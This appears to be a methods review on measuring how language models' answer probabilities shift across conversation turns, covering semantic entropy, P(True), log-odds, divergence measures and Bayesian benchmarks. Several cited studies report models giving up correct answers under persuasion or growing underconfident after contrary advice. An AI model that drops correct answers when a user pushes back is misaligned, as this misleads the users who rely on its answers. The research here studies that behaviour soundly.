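Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, used this method on ten instruction-tuned Llama, Qwen and Gemma models of 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. Their questionnaire has 96 everyday situations, each with six first-person replies. Each reply was written to express a different belief about oneself (that one is worthless, unlovable, incapable, worthy, lovable or capable). A reply's score is its mean log-probability per token, and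 the highest-scoring reply counts as the model's choice. Nine clinically trained raters who did not know the intended beliefs matched 79.5% of the replies to the intended belief, compared with 16.7% expected by chance. The replies to each situation are similar in length, which makes their scores easier to compare.

The researchers then trained a version of each model on brief reactions, such as thoughts about a late bus, that expressed one of the beliefs. They tested these versions on kinds of questions not covered in training, such as how the model would cope or why something had happened. The share of items on which the model chose the trained belief rose by 14 to 24 percentage points from a baseline of 16.7%.

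Some sentences are more probable than others whatever comes before them, and training on one kind of sentence can make that kind more probable everywhere. To correct for this, Wu and colleagues subtracted the score that each reply received after the neutral prompt "Say something." Suppose reply X scores −1.2 after the situation and −1.0 after the neutral prompt, while reply Y scores −1.5 and −1.9. X has the higher raw score, but Y has the higher corrected score, at +0.4 compared with −0.2 for X. With this correction, the shift in Llama-3.1-8B fell from over 20 points to 6.1, and it was no longer specific to the trained belief.

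One interpretation is that the raw scores mostly measured a general readiness to write sentences like those in the training data. Another is that a belief about oneself applies in every situation, so the subtraction removes part of the belief along with the wording. Some evidence supports the second interpretation. On factual questions that both versions answered correctly, models trained to be "incapable" gave "I don't know" about three to six times the probability that "capable" models did, although the phrase occurred in only 4 of the 343 training replies. But this test also compared the probabilities of supplied answers, so it does not show what the models would write in a chat.

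Wu and colleagues changed the model's weights through training, whereas a conversation changes only the context. Their closest equivalent to a conversation was a persona description in the prompt, which also shifted choices towards the described belief. When they controlled for the semantic similarity between the replies and the training text, the belief-specific effect of the prompt fell from 0.28 to 0.02 in their regression, with an interval that included zero. The belief-specific effect of training remained under the same control. A reply could therefore score higher during a conversation because it resembles something in the context, even if the model would not act on the opinion the reply expresses.

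### Spread over several right answers

An answer can have a low probability, and the entropy can be high, either because the model is in doubt or because the question has several right answers. When asked to name a prime number below ten, a model that knows the primes might give 2, 3, 5 and 7 a probability of 0.25 each. The entropy is then ln 4, or about 1.39, even though all four answers are right. A model that divides its probability equally between four cities when asked for the capital of Australia has the same entropy, but at most one of its answers is right.

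The request for a prime also shows how an answer's probability can change without the model changing its position. If the user mentions 7 in passing, the model might give 7 a probability of 0.9 at the next turn and still treat 2, 3 and 5 as equally correct answers.

Kadavath and colleagues credit Owain Evans with an example of the opposite problem. One way to estimate whether a model knows an answer is to sample several answers and measure the share that are right. But a model that picks integers at random, when asked for a composite integer between 1 and 100, would be right about 75% of the time, so it would appear to know what a composite number is.

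### Semantic entropy

Some of the spread in free text comes from different wordings of one answer. Kuhn and colleagues proposed semantic entropy to remove this part. They sample several answers to the same question, ten in their main experiments, and compare them in pairs with a smaller language model trained to detect entailment, the relation in which one statement follows from another. Two answers go into the same cluster if each entails the other in the context of the question. The probability of a cluster $c$ is the sum of the probabilities of its answers, and the semantic entropy is the entropy over clusters:

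$$SE(x) = -\sum_c p(c \mid x)\,\ln p(c \mid x)$$

In their example, a model answers a question about the capital of France with "Paris" (probability 0.5), "It's Paris" (0.4) or "London" (0.1). The entropy over the three strings is 0.94. Grouping the first two, which have the same meaning, gives clusters with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy falls to 0.33. If the second answer had been "Rome", all three would have different meanings and the entropy would stay at 0.94.

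The samples contain only some of the possible answers, so the researcher has to estimate the sum. The formula in the paper averages $-\ln p(c \mid x)$ over the clusters. Taken literally, this gives every cluster equal weight, so the result for the clusters with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 is 1.20. Weighting each cluster by its probability gives the correct 0.33.

With the 30-billion-parameter OPT model, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA, higher than the entropy over strings with or without length normalisation. Counting the clusters did nearly as well on TriviaQA (0.79) but worse on CoQA (0.66). On TriviaQA, ten samples formed 1.9 clusters on average when the model's answer was right and 3.9 when it was wrong. The grouping matched human labels on 92.7% of a checked sample from TriviaQA and 95.5% of one from CoQA.

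Kuhn and colleagues evaluate semantic entropy with AUROC because calibration is hard to define for free text. To find the probability a model gives an answer, one would have to add up the probabilities of every possible way of phrasing it. An ECE based on the probability of a single wording therefore compares accuracy with only part of the answer's probability.

Semantic entropy does not solve the problem of the primes, because 2, 3, 5 and 7 mean different things and stay in four clusters. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) divides uncertainty into an aleatoric part, the spread of answers under a given model, and an epistemic part, which comes from missing information about which model is right. Semantic entropy estimates the aleatoric part. It works well on trivia with one right answer, where a wide spread usually means the model does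 not know it, but gives less guidance on open requests and matters of opinion. Like token entropy, it also does not show which answer the model favors, so a model that says only "Paris" at one turn and only "Rome" at the next scores 0 both times.

### P(True)

Another way to avoid dependence on wording is to have the model judge its own answer. Kadavath and colleagues sampled an answer from the model, showed it the question with this proposed answer, and asked whether the answer was (A) True or (B) False. They called the probability of "(A)" P(True). This method turns a free-text answer into a question with two options, so the earlier choices about normalising and ordering the labels apply here too. P(True) is more useful for the primes example, where the answer 7 can have a probability of 0.25 and a P(True) of 0.99.

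The 2022 experiments tested the same base models as the multiple-choice tests, with up to 52 billion parameters, on trivia, predicting the last word of a passage, arithmetic, mathematical word problems and code. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. With 20 examples it was reasonably well calibrated, though the examples improved calibration more than they helped separate right answers from wrong ones. The 52-billion-parameter model's answers with a P(True) above 50% were right far more often than its answers overall, and this gap grew with model size.

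Performance on short answers improved further when the prompt first listed five answers sampled from the model as brainstormed ideas. The list may help because it shows how much the answers vary, which is also the information semantic entropy uses. The gain was smaller for code and mathematical solutions, where two samples rarely look alike.

Models were also worse at judging their own answers than other text. According to Kadavath and colleagues, a model tends to rate its own samples as plausible, and it usually has no explicit way to distinguish tokens it wrote from tokens someone else supplied. Models of every size were better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones when smaller models had written them.

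How well P(True) works depends on the model. When Kuhn and colleagues tried it on OPT models, with ten examples in the prompt instead of 20, it predicted correctness much worse than semantic entropy did on both TriviaQA and CoQA. Neither result is much evidence about current instruction-tuned models, which differ from these base models in ability and calibration.

P(True) is useful in a conversation because the researcher can ask the model to judge the same proposed answer after every turn. For a related measure, P(Sufficient), the researcher asks the model whether the information so far is enough to settle the answer. However, everything said so far can affect the model's verdict, including the model's own repetitions of the answer.

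### Confident errors on questions the model can answer

All of these measures can be high for a wrong answer, which is unsurprising if the model has learned something false. Simhi and colleagues looked for a more surprising case, in which a model gives a wrong answer with high confidence to a question that it otherwise answers correctly.

They began with questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, another set of factual questions, and kept those that a model answered correctly under greedy decoding and in all five random samples. Then they put the same questions into two new settings. In one, a child asks for help with a school project. In the other, a student called Bob answers questions in a hard test, and the text contains deliberate spelling mistakes. Some of the answers were now wrong, and the researchers measured the model's confidence in these using the probability of the first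 answer token, the gap between the two most probable tokens, and semantic entropy.

For each measure, they set the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones, using equal numbers of both. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers fell on the confident side of the threshold. The models were base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, along with the base version of Gemma-2-27B. The larger Gemma was about as confident in its errors as the smaller one. Instruction tuning made the models more confident in their errors. With the child's prompt, about 20% of the base Mistral's errors had a probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the tuned version's errors had a probability of at least 0.9.

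Some errors above the threshold are expected whenever two distributions overlap, so the percentages alone don't establish a special kind of error. The stronger evidence is that confident errors in the two settings fell on the same questions more often than chance would predict. For Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, the two sets of confident errors overlapped by 27.4%, compared with 3.6% for randomly chosen errors.

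In the setting with Bob, the model might also give a wrong answer a high probability because Bob is likely to make mistakes. The text describes Alice as the smarter student and says that most students get at most three of the four questions right. Confident errors also occurred with the child's prompt, which describes no weak student, so role-play cannot account for all of them.

Confidence was still informative, since right answers had higher scores than wrong ones at every threshold. But a high score shows only that the model is very likely to give this answer in this context. A model that gives a wrong answer with high confidence may still be able to produce the right one, and might not repeat the error if the request were phrased differently. A researcher can check whether the right answer is still available by asking the question again in an empty conversation. The prompts contained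 no argument for a wrong answer, so even a change of tone or setting during a conversation could produce a confident error. A stricter confidence threshold would catch more of these errors, but it would also reject more right answers, many of which had low confidence too.

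## What counts as a change of position between two turns

A researcher can compute any of these scores at two turns and subtract one from the other. The result is a position shift only if both scores belong to the same answer. If $p_t(a)$ is the probability of answer $a$ at turn $t$, and $b$ is an answer it competes with, the shift between turns $s$ and $t$ is either a difference in probability or a difference in log-odds:

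$$\Delta p = p_t(a) - p_s(a) \qquad\qquad \Delta \ell = \ln\frac{p_t(a)}{p_t(b)} - \ln\frac{p_s(a)}{p_s(b)}$$

### Choosing the answer to follow

The answer $a$ could be the model's initial choice, its current choice, or a reference answer the researcher fixes in advance. It matters which one the researcher uses. Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia and it favours Sydney. The user correctly says that Parliament used to sit in Melbourne, and the model switches to Melbourne. The user then adds that Parliament moved in 1927 to a city built for the purpose, and the model switches to Canberra.

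| Turn | Sydney | Melbourne | Canberra |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

Between turns 1 and 2, the probability of the initial choice (Sydney) falls by 0.35 and that of the correct answer (Canberra) falls by 0.05. But the probability of the leading answer rises from 0.50 to 0.60, so the model looks more confident. Between turns 2 and 3, Canberra's probability rises by 0.30, while the probability of the leading answer falls from 0.60 to 0.55. Tracking only the leading answer's probability would therefore show a drop in confidence when the model switches to the correct answer.

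The probability of the leading answer is therefore not a position shift. It only measures how settled the model is at each turn.

Choosing $a$ by looking at the results can also make noise look like a shift. Suppose a model is undecided between A and B, and small differences in the wording of its replies put the probability of A at 0.55 or 0.45 with equal chance at every measurement. The option that leads at turn 1 starts at 0.55 and averages 0.50 at turn 2, so it loses 0.05 on average even though the model is still undecided. The option that leads at turn 2 shows an average gain of 0.05 for the same reason. If $a$ is always A, the average doesn't change between turns.

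For factual questions, the correct answer is usually the best reference. When a researcher compares it with a fixed false answer, as in *Layer of Truth*, the model's preference changes when the log-odds change sign. Questions of opinion have no correct answer, but a researcher can choose one side, such as support for a policy, and track its probability across turns.

The initial choice is still the natural target for measuring how firmly a model holds to its first answer. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, tracked the normalised probability of the initial response through repeated challenges in 12 instruction-tuned models of 3 to 72 billion parameters. Their measure of movement is unsigned, so it counts a gain of 0.2 the same as a loss of 0.2 and doesn't show whether the answer flipped.

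### Measuring on a copy of the conversation

Asking a model for its position adds text to the conversation, and that text could affect everything that follows. The solution is to ask the probe question in a copy:

1. Stop the conversation after turn $t$ and copy all of it, including the system prompt (the instructions at the top) and the model's replies.
2. Add the probe question to the copy, in the same words at every turn, and end the prompt where the answer is due.
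3. Read the probabilities of the answer labels.
4. Discard the copy and continue the original conversation.

Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) used this procedure in *BayesBench* with seven instruction-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models of 3 to 70 billion parameters. They gave the models evidence one piece at a time and corrected each measurement for position bias with cyclic permutation. They sampled the replies in the conversation at a temperature of 0.7, so two runs of the same conversation could diverge.

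*Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* also kept its check out of the conversation history. After each persuasive message, it asked the original question again, requested only Yes or No, and read the log-probability of the first token. An appendix says the check has no persuasion context. Taken literally, that would mean an empty conversation, where the user's earlier messages couldn't change the answer. The copy of the conversation used for the check has to contain the persuasive messages, and only the probe question should leave them out.

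The researcher also has to decide whether to end the copied conversation before or after the model's reply. Ending it before the reply isolates the effect of the user's message. If the copy includes the reply, and the reply contains a polite concession, the next answer may simply continue that concession.

The alternative is to measure inside the conversation, as *Persuade Me if You Can* (Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues, 2025) does. In its framework, PMIYC, one model argues for a claim while another replies and rates its agreement with the claim from 1 to 5. The second model receives its earlier ratings along with the conversation, so one rating can influence the next. Asking for a rating can also affect the answers. In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, asking for a confidence score with each answer made models less resistant to persuasion on average in 12 of 18 combinations of model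 and dataset.

### Differences in probability and in log-odds

The appendix of *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* prints the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" for several questions to illustrate how to read log-probabilities. The probability of "No" is 66.41% for whether *Melrose Place* is a spin-off of *90210*, and 89.96% for whether two-cycle and two-stroke oil are the same. To show the arithmetic, the table treats these figures as if one question had moved from the lower value to the higher, and compares this with a move from 99% to 99.9%. The gap between the two figures is not an actual position shift, because they come from different questions.

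| | 66.41% to 89.96% | 99% to 99.9% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Change in probability | +0.236 | +0.009 |
| Odds of No over Yes | 2.0 to 9.0 | 99 to 999 |
| Log-odds | 0.68 to 2.19 | 4.60 to 6.91 |
| Change in log-odds | +1.51 | +2.31 |

The first move is 26 times as large as the second in probability but smaller in log-odds. The log-odds of 0.68 for *Melrose Place* are the printed log-probability of No (−0.409) minus that of Yes (−1.091). *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) uses the same subtraction on stories in which someone moves an object, comparing a word for the old location, such as "box", with one for the new, such as "basket".

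A difference in probability measures how much the model's answers would change. If the model answered 100 times at temperature 1, the first move would add about 24 No answers and the second about one. A difference in log-odds measures how much the remaining doubt has shrunk relative to its earlier size. The probability of Yes falls by a factor of about 3 in the first move, from 33.6% to 10.0%, and by a factor of 10 in the second, from 1% to 0.1%.

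Log-odds are sensitive near certainty. A move from 99.9% to 99.99% adds 2.30 to the log-odds but changes fewer than one answer in a thousand. When a researcher averages log-odds over many questions, a few near-certain ones can dominate the result, even when their changes came from formatting. Probability differences instead compress changes near 0 and 1. An argument that cuts a model's odds from 999 to 1 down to 99 to 1 lowers the probability by only 0.9 percentage points, although it might leave the model much easier to persuade at the next turn. I would be wary of any study that reported only one of the two measures.

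With more than two options, the log-odds also depend on which answer is used for comparison. Between turns 1 and 2 of the conversation about Australia, the log-odds of Canberra over Melbourne fall by 1.28, while the log-odds of Canberra over Sydney rise by 1.02. Both figures are correct, but the log-odds of Canberra over all other answers combined fall by 0.25, which is closer to what most people would mean by a change in the model's position on Canberra.

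### Distances between whole distributions

A researcher who doesn't want to single out one answer can compare the full sets of option probabilities. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute changes:

$$\mathrm{TVD}(p_s, p_t) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_a |p_t(a) - p_s(a)|$$

Total variation distance is the amount of probability that has moved from some options to others, and it ranges from 0 to 1. In the Australian example, it is 0.40 between turns 1 and 2. Samanta and colleagues use it to compare a model's probabilities with those of an ideal reasoner, but it works equally well for comparing two turns.

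Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence weights the log ratio of the probabilities:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_s \,\|\, p_t) = \sum_a p_s(a) \ln \frac{p_s(a)}{p_t(a)}$$

The order of the turns affects the result. For the move from 66.41% to 89.96%, it is 0.204 with the earlier turn first and 0.152 with the later turn first. It becomes infinite if an option with some probability in $p_s$ has none in $p_t$, which can happen when software returns only the top few tokens and the researcher fills in the rest with zeros. Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids both problems by comparing each distribution with the average $m$ of the two:

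$$\mathrm{JSD}(p_s, p_t) = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_s \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_t \,\|\, m)$$

This divergence is 0.042 for the first move and 0.002 for the move from 99% to 99.9%. KL divergence is also larger for the first move, whichever order the two distributions are taken in. Both divergences therefore rank the moves as the difference in probability does, unlike the difference in log-odds.

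Unlike entropy, these distances detect a complete reversal. A change from 90% Yes to 90% No gives a total variation distance of 0.80. But they have no direction, so they can't distinguish a correction from a new mistake. Adding them up over several turns also doesn't give the net change. If a model changes position and then changes back, the signed shifts sum to zero, but the distances between successive turns sum to a positive number.

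Distances such as total variation also ignore any order among the options. In one *BayesBench* task, the model rates the urgency of a patient's case on four levels: emergency, urgent, observation and routine. Moving 0.2 of the probability from emergency to urgent gives the same total variation distance as moving it from emergency to routine. If the levels are numbered 1 to 4, the mean changes by 0.2 in the first case and 0.6 in the second.

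### Comparison conditions

A shift after an argument doesn't show that the argument caused it. The conversation is also longer, the model has been asked again, and its first answer is now part of the text. To separate these causes, a researcher can continue copies of the same conversation in different ways.

The simplest comparison is with a neutral turn. Suppose the log-odds of the initial answer are 2.2, and fall to 0.7 after an argument or to 1.8 after a neutral message instead. The argument accounts for a change of $-1.5 - (-0.4) = -1.1$, since the other 0.4 of the drop would have happened without it.

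A neutral message is hard to write. Tran asked the model to answer again and included the words "Do not change your answer unless you are sure you were wrong." These words discourage a change, so subtracting the message's effect could exaggerate the effect of an argument. His shorter version, "Again, briefly.", is closer to neutral, although any repeated question might suggest dissatisfaction with the first answer. In some of Tran's other conditions, the user named an answer without calling the model wrong. Such a turn helps separate the effect of an argument from the effect of merely mentioning an answer, which can raise that answer's probability by itself, as in the example of the primes.

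Rewording the probe question tests whether the shift depends on one phrasing. The evidence on how much phrasing matters is indirect. *MuSeToM* (2026) asked four models whether a character in a story had changed their belief, using two wordings and either two or three answer options. With the original wording, adding an "uncertain" option reduced the share of "changed" answers from 76.7% to 59.2% on stories with a cue for a change, and from 41.7% to 35.0% on difficult stories without such a cue. These figures don't apply directly to a model's own position, because the models were judging a character and the experiment collected only one answer per condition. But they suggest that asking "Has your view changed?" is risky. Repeating the original question and calculating the change avoids suggesting to the model that its view has changed.

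To test whether added text alone changes the probabilities, the researcher can replace the argument with a message that has the same number of tokens but is irrelevant to the question, at the same point in the conversation. The researcher also has to control the length of the model's reply, for example by supplying a fixed one.

Finally, the researcher can hide the model's earlier answer. A model that sees its own "Yes" may repeat it for consistency or treat it as evidence. Deleting the answer from the copy of the conversation, or replacing it with a neutral acknowledgement, shows how much the model's position depends on it. A replacement of similar length is the better test, because deletion also shortens the text and may leave the user's next message without anything to refer to. Samanta and colleagues presented the same evidence either in a running conversation or all at once in a fresh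 prompt. The fresh prompt removes both the model's replies and the division into turns, so either change could explain a difference in results.

### Repeated measurements are not independent

Five measurements of one conversation don't amount to five conversations. Each turn contains all the earlier ones, so a conversation with a high log-odds at turn 2 will usually have a high log-odds at turn 3. For an average over $n$ conversations with $k$ turns each, and a correlation of $\rho$ between turns, the effective number of independent measurements is roughly

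$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{nk}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

With 100 conversations, five turns each and a correlation of 0.8 between turns in the same conversation, the 500 measurements give about as much information as 119 independent ones. The easiest remedy is to compute one shift per conversation, such as the last turn minus the first, and analyse those shifts.

Conversations about the same question also tend to have similar outcomes, because a model is much easier to argue out of its answer on some questions than on others. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* tested each question under seven persuasion conditions, and GPT-4o-mini gave up its correct answers roughly a third of the time. If the conditions were independent and each had a one-in-three chance of success, we would expect 448 times as many questions to flip in exactly one condition as in all seven. In fact, 158 questions flipped in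 only one condition and 241 flipped in all seven.

Results from the same question are correlated, and standard errors that ignore this will be too small. The paper resampled the questions 1,000 times within each of four types of appeal, then averaged over the types to get confidence intervals. If the four sets of draws were separate, the intervals treat the same question under four appeals as four unrelated questions. With a correlation of 0.5 between appeals, the correct interval would be about 1.6 times as wide. Resampling whole questions, each with all its conversations and turns, solves the problem. Tran similarly treats each combination of model and dataset as one unit and doesn't count copies run with different random seeds as independent.

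A mixed-effects model is another option, and it makes use of every turn. It describes the log-odds for question $q$, conversation $c$ and turn $t$ as

$$\ell_{qct} = \alpha + \beta_t + \gamma_t A_c + u_q + v_c + \varepsilon_{qct}$$

Here $A_c$ is 1 if the conversation contains the argument and 0 if it contains the neutral turns. The term $\beta_t$ is the change that occurs without the argument, $\gamma_t$ is the additional shift from the argument, $u_q$ accounts for differences between questions, and $v_c$ accounts for differences between conversations. If the argument works much better on some questions than on others, the equation also needs a term that lets its effect vary by question.

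The analysis must also account for conversations that end early. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* has no confidence scores for a conversation after the answer flips, so an average at turn 4 covers only conversations in which the answer has not yet flipped. That average could rise over the turns even if confidence fell in every conversation. PMIYC stops once the model reports full agreement, and its plot of average agreement fills the missing turns with 5, the maximum score. This keeps every conversation in the average but assumes that agreement would not have dropped.

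An average shift can also combine two very different groups of answers. Tran found that when a user argued for a wrong answer, Qwen2.5-7B's P(True) on TriviaQA fell by 0.26 on average, but by 0.85 for the answers that changed from right to wrong. The overall average is what one would expect if P(True) fell by about that much for 30% of answers and hardly changed for the rest. A histogram of the shifts would show any such split.

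The starting probability is worth controlling for, but it does not fully determine how far a position will move. Dies and colleagues trained classifiers on hidden states to estimate the probability a model assigns to a claim, both alone and given each of the other claims it doesn't reject. They define a claim's stability as the share of those other claims that leave its probability above a threshold. Among claims with similar probabilities, the less stable ones moved more under challenge in 83.3% of model-subject combinations. Two experiments with the same starting confidence could therefore produce different shifts because they used different claims.

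### Changed answers, reported agreement and behaviour

A written answer changes when another option becomes more probable, so a changed answer is a poor measure of the size of the shift. If a model's probability of Yes falls from 0.51 to 0.49, the answer flips, but the log-odds change by only 0.08. If the probability falls from 0.99 to 0.51, the log-odds change by 4.56 and the answer stays the same. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* uses "belief shift" for a reversed answer, not for a position shift as defined here.

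The written reply and the answer to the probe question can also differ at the same turn. In one of the paper's printed conversations, GPT-4o-mini correctly says that the film *The Terminal* was based on a true story. The user then claims that it was not, and the next reply opens with "No", but the probe shows a change only at turn 4. The "No" could accept the user's negative statement or reject it, and the rest of the reply describes the real refugee who inspired the film.

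In a clearer, medical example, the user claims that certain risk factors for heart attacks affect women and men equally, and the reply changes from No to Yes at turn 2, one turn before the check records a change. In all six printed conversations about persuasion, the opening word of the reply changes one to three turns before the check does. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often this happens.

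Software can also misread written answers. Tran's scorer marks an answer correct if it contains the correct name, so it would accept "Norman Rockwell, not Edward Hopper" when the right answer is Hopper.

Self-reported agreement is a different measurement again. The model generates a number on a scale, and the researcher compares the numbers. PMIYC divides the change by the largest change possible in that direction. If $s_0$ is the first rating and $s_t$ the last, an increase scores

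$$\mathrm{NCA} = \frac{s_t - s_0}{5 - s_0}$$

and a decrease is divided by $s_0 - 1$ instead. Moving from 2 to 4 scores 0.67, but moving from 4 to 5 scores 1, because no further increase was possible. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* uses a scale from 0 to 100 and counts movement away from the model's initial side as positive, so changes from 30 to 60 and from 70 to 40 both score +30. The formula assigns no direction to a model that starts at exactly 50.

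Bozdag and colleagues checked the consistency of their ratings by asking five models for each rating five more times. Llama-3.1-8B's repeated ratings had an average standard deviation of 0.49, and its original rating matched the most common repeated rating only 16% of the time. Llama-3.3-70B's repeated ratings hardly varied, with a standard deviation of 0.03, but a quarter of its original ratings still differed from the most common repeated rating. Random variation doesn't explain that second result well, so something about how the question was asked probably changed the rating. Such a change between turns would look like persuasion.

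The ratings mostly matched what the models wrote. In 125 conversations, human annotators agreed with the models' ratings 76% of the time on whether the model supported, opposed or was neutral about the claim. But a model can also end up rating something other than the original claim. With misinformation, average agreement dropped when the models gave their final decision. Bozdag and colleagues attribute this to persuaders drifting from the original claim, so that the other model was agreeing with the latest argument until the final prompt restated the claim. A fixed probe question would have asked about the original claim at every turn.

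Behaviour is less directly tied to the probabilities, since a model could favour an answer when asked and not act on it. Bozdag and colleagues tested this with multiple-choice tasks and found that the choices matched the reported opinion more than 90% of the time in most settings. One task rewrote the five ratings as sentences, so agreement there shows consistency between two ways of reporting an opinion. The other required a choice between a correct answer and the false one the persuader had argued for. In 64% to 78% of cases, the model both gave a supportive rating and chose the false answer, which is better evidence that the persuasion affected more than the rating. That choice is still an answer to a question, so testing behaviour itself would require a task in which the model uses the claim without being asked about it, such as planning a trip to the seat of the Australian government.

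## Comparing a position shift with Bayesian updating

A comparison condition can show which message caused a position shift, but not whether the shift was the right size. A model should lose confidence when it receives good evidence against its answer, so a large shift can be correct, and shifting too little can be a mistake. The usual standard is Bayes' rule, which gives how confident someone should be after seeing new evidence, based on how confident they were before and how strong the evidence is.

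### Bayes' rule in log-odds

With two possible answers, A and B, the rule is simplest in log-odds. The confidence before the evidence $E$ is the prior, and the confidence afterwards is the posterior:

$$\ln\frac{P(B \mid E)}{P(A \mid E)} = \ln\frac{P(B)}{P(A)} + \ln\frac{P(E \mid B)}{P(E \mid A)}$$

The last term compares how likely the evidence would be if B were right with how likely it would be if A were right. It doesn't contain the prior, so the same evidence shifts the log-odds by the same amount whatever the starting point.

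Suppose a model has 80% confidence in B, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time says A. The adviser would say this with probability 0.3 if B were right and 0.7 if A were right. The log-odds of B start at ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, and change by ln(0.3/0.7), or −0.85. That leaves 0.54, or 63% confidence. If the adviser had said B, the log-odds would have risen by 0.85, giving 90% confidence.

In this example, contrary advice should lower the model's confidence in B by 17 percentage points, from 80% to 63%, while equally strong agreeing advice should raise it by only 10. A fall larger than the corresponding rise is therefore not by itself a sign of bias. The model should also keep B as its answer, since 63% is more than half. With two options, it should switch only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than the model's initial confidence.

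### The city-latitude experiment

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) compared models with this standard in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*. Most of their results are for Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight model from Google. They asked it for the latitude of a city and gave two options, such as 16.8 and 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak. In a second prompt, they told Gemma what another language model had answered and how accurate that model was, from 50% to 100% in steps of ten, and asked for its final answer.

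The researchers invented the other model and made its answer agree with Gemma's first answer or contradict it, or replaced it with "xx". They also either showed Gemma its own first answer or replaced that with "xx". The experiment had 36 conditions, with the same 2,000 questions in each. Hiding the first answer would be impossible with human subjects, because they remember what they said.

The researchers measured the probability of Gemma's first choice at both turns, even when Gemma switched to the other option. They divided the logits by a temperature of 3.3, which they had fitted on 40,000 separate questions. Gemma answered 75.6% of those questions correctly, and its scaled probabilities had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.09 and an area under the ROC curve (AUROC) of 0.88.

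Gemma changed 32.5% of its answers when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. After contrary advice, it reversed 85.0% of its answers when the first answer was hidden and 39.2% when it was visible. When the first answer was visible, Gemma changed it only after contrary advice. The averages imply that Gemma also changed about 12% of its answers when it saw neither advice nor its own answer. Only random sampling and the new wording of the prompt can explain those changes.

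For each question, Kumaran and colleagues calculated the ideal final confidence from the scaled first-turn probability, the advice and its stated accuracy. The table gives the average gap between observed and ideal confidence. Positive values mean overconfidence in the first answer, and negative values underconfidence.

| Advice | First answer | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
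| None | Hidden | 0.001 | −0.079 | −0.154 |
| None | Shown | 0.210 | 0.144 | 0.136 |
| Agrees | Hidden | 0.051 | 0.027 | −0.015 |
| Agrees | Shown | 0.090 | 0.069 | 0.047 |
| Disagrees | Hidden | −0.300 | −0.338 | −0.312 |
| Disagrees | Shown | 0.086 | 0.007 | −0.250 |

The first row is the baseline, where the models received no new information. Gemma 3 12B's average confidence stayed where it should, so the second prompt alone did not shift it. But GPT-4o's average confidence fell by 0.154, and it changed 35.2% of its answers. About half of its underconfidence after contrary advice could therefore come from the second prompt, where the model read that its answer had been replaced and that it could change its answer.

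In the last row, where the models see both their own answer and contrary advice, the small averages for the two Gemma models probably come from two errors in opposite directions, not from nearly correct updating. Seeing the answer raises their confidence, and contrary advice lowers it too far.

### Why a visible answer raises confidence

In a regression across all the conditions, seeing its own first answer raised Gemma 3 12B's confidence in that answer by 0.21. The model had written only a letter, without any reasoning, and it saw the same question again, so the letter gave it no information about the city that it couldn't already work out from the question. A person might reasonably trust an earlier answer more because they remember working it out. Kumaran and colleagues call the model's rise in confidence a choice-supportive bias, after the human tendency to rate an option more highly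 once it has been chosen.

The simplest explanation would be that the model copies the answer already in the conversation. To test this, the researchers asked which of two two-digit numbers was even, a task on which the model made no errors, and sometimes replaced its first answer with the wrong one. The model changed 74.5% of the planted wrong answers but only 8.8% of its own correct ones, so it was still processing the question. The test is less informative about partial copying, because the planted errors were easy to detect. A visible letter could have more influence on latitude questions, where the model often has low confidence.

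The researchers also tested whether the model keeps answers it can see because text in the prompt outweighs knowledge stored in the weights. They invented cities and put 400 city-latitude pairs in the prompt, so that all the relevant information was in the context. The model still changed fewer answers when it could see its first answer (17.2%) than when it couldn't (33.2%).

The effect depended on who had supposedly written the answer. When the prompt attributed the visible answer to another model of similar size, Gemma changed 33.2% of answers with the answer visible and 31.3% with it hidden, which was not a significant difference. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found a similar dependence in their six open-weight models, which were up to 26% more confident in their own answers than in identical answers from a user. Presenting the model's answer as the user's text when asking for confidence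 reduced the overconfidence. This matters for measuring position shifts because a model's confidence in an answer can change when the same words move to another speaker's turn.

Kumaran and colleagues interpret the effect as a drive for self-consistency, but their experiments support only the narrower conclusion that the attribution changes the probabilities. Instruction tuning on conversations in which assistants rarely contradict themselves might produce the same pattern, and they did not compare base models with tuned ones. *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators* also reports a choice-supportive bias, in tests of up to 19 models with tasks adapted from human memory and evaluation studies. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) examines stated confidence and separates commitment to an answer from the chance that it is right.

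### How strongly contrary advice moves confidence

Kumaran and colleagues used the conditions in which the first answer was hidden, so that seeing it would not affect the model's response to advice. They divided each observed change in confidence by the change predicted by Bayes' rule. For Gemma 3 12B, the average ratio was 2.58 for contrary advice and 1.10 for agreeing advice.

In the example above, a ratio of 2.58 would lower confidence in B from 80% to 37%, instead of the Bayesian 63%, and the model would switch to A. A ratio of 1.10 would raise confidence in B from 80% to 91%, instead of the Bayesian 90%. In log-odds, these shifts are 2.3 and 1.1 times the Bayesian ones, so the imbalance in this example doesn't come from measuring in probabilities.

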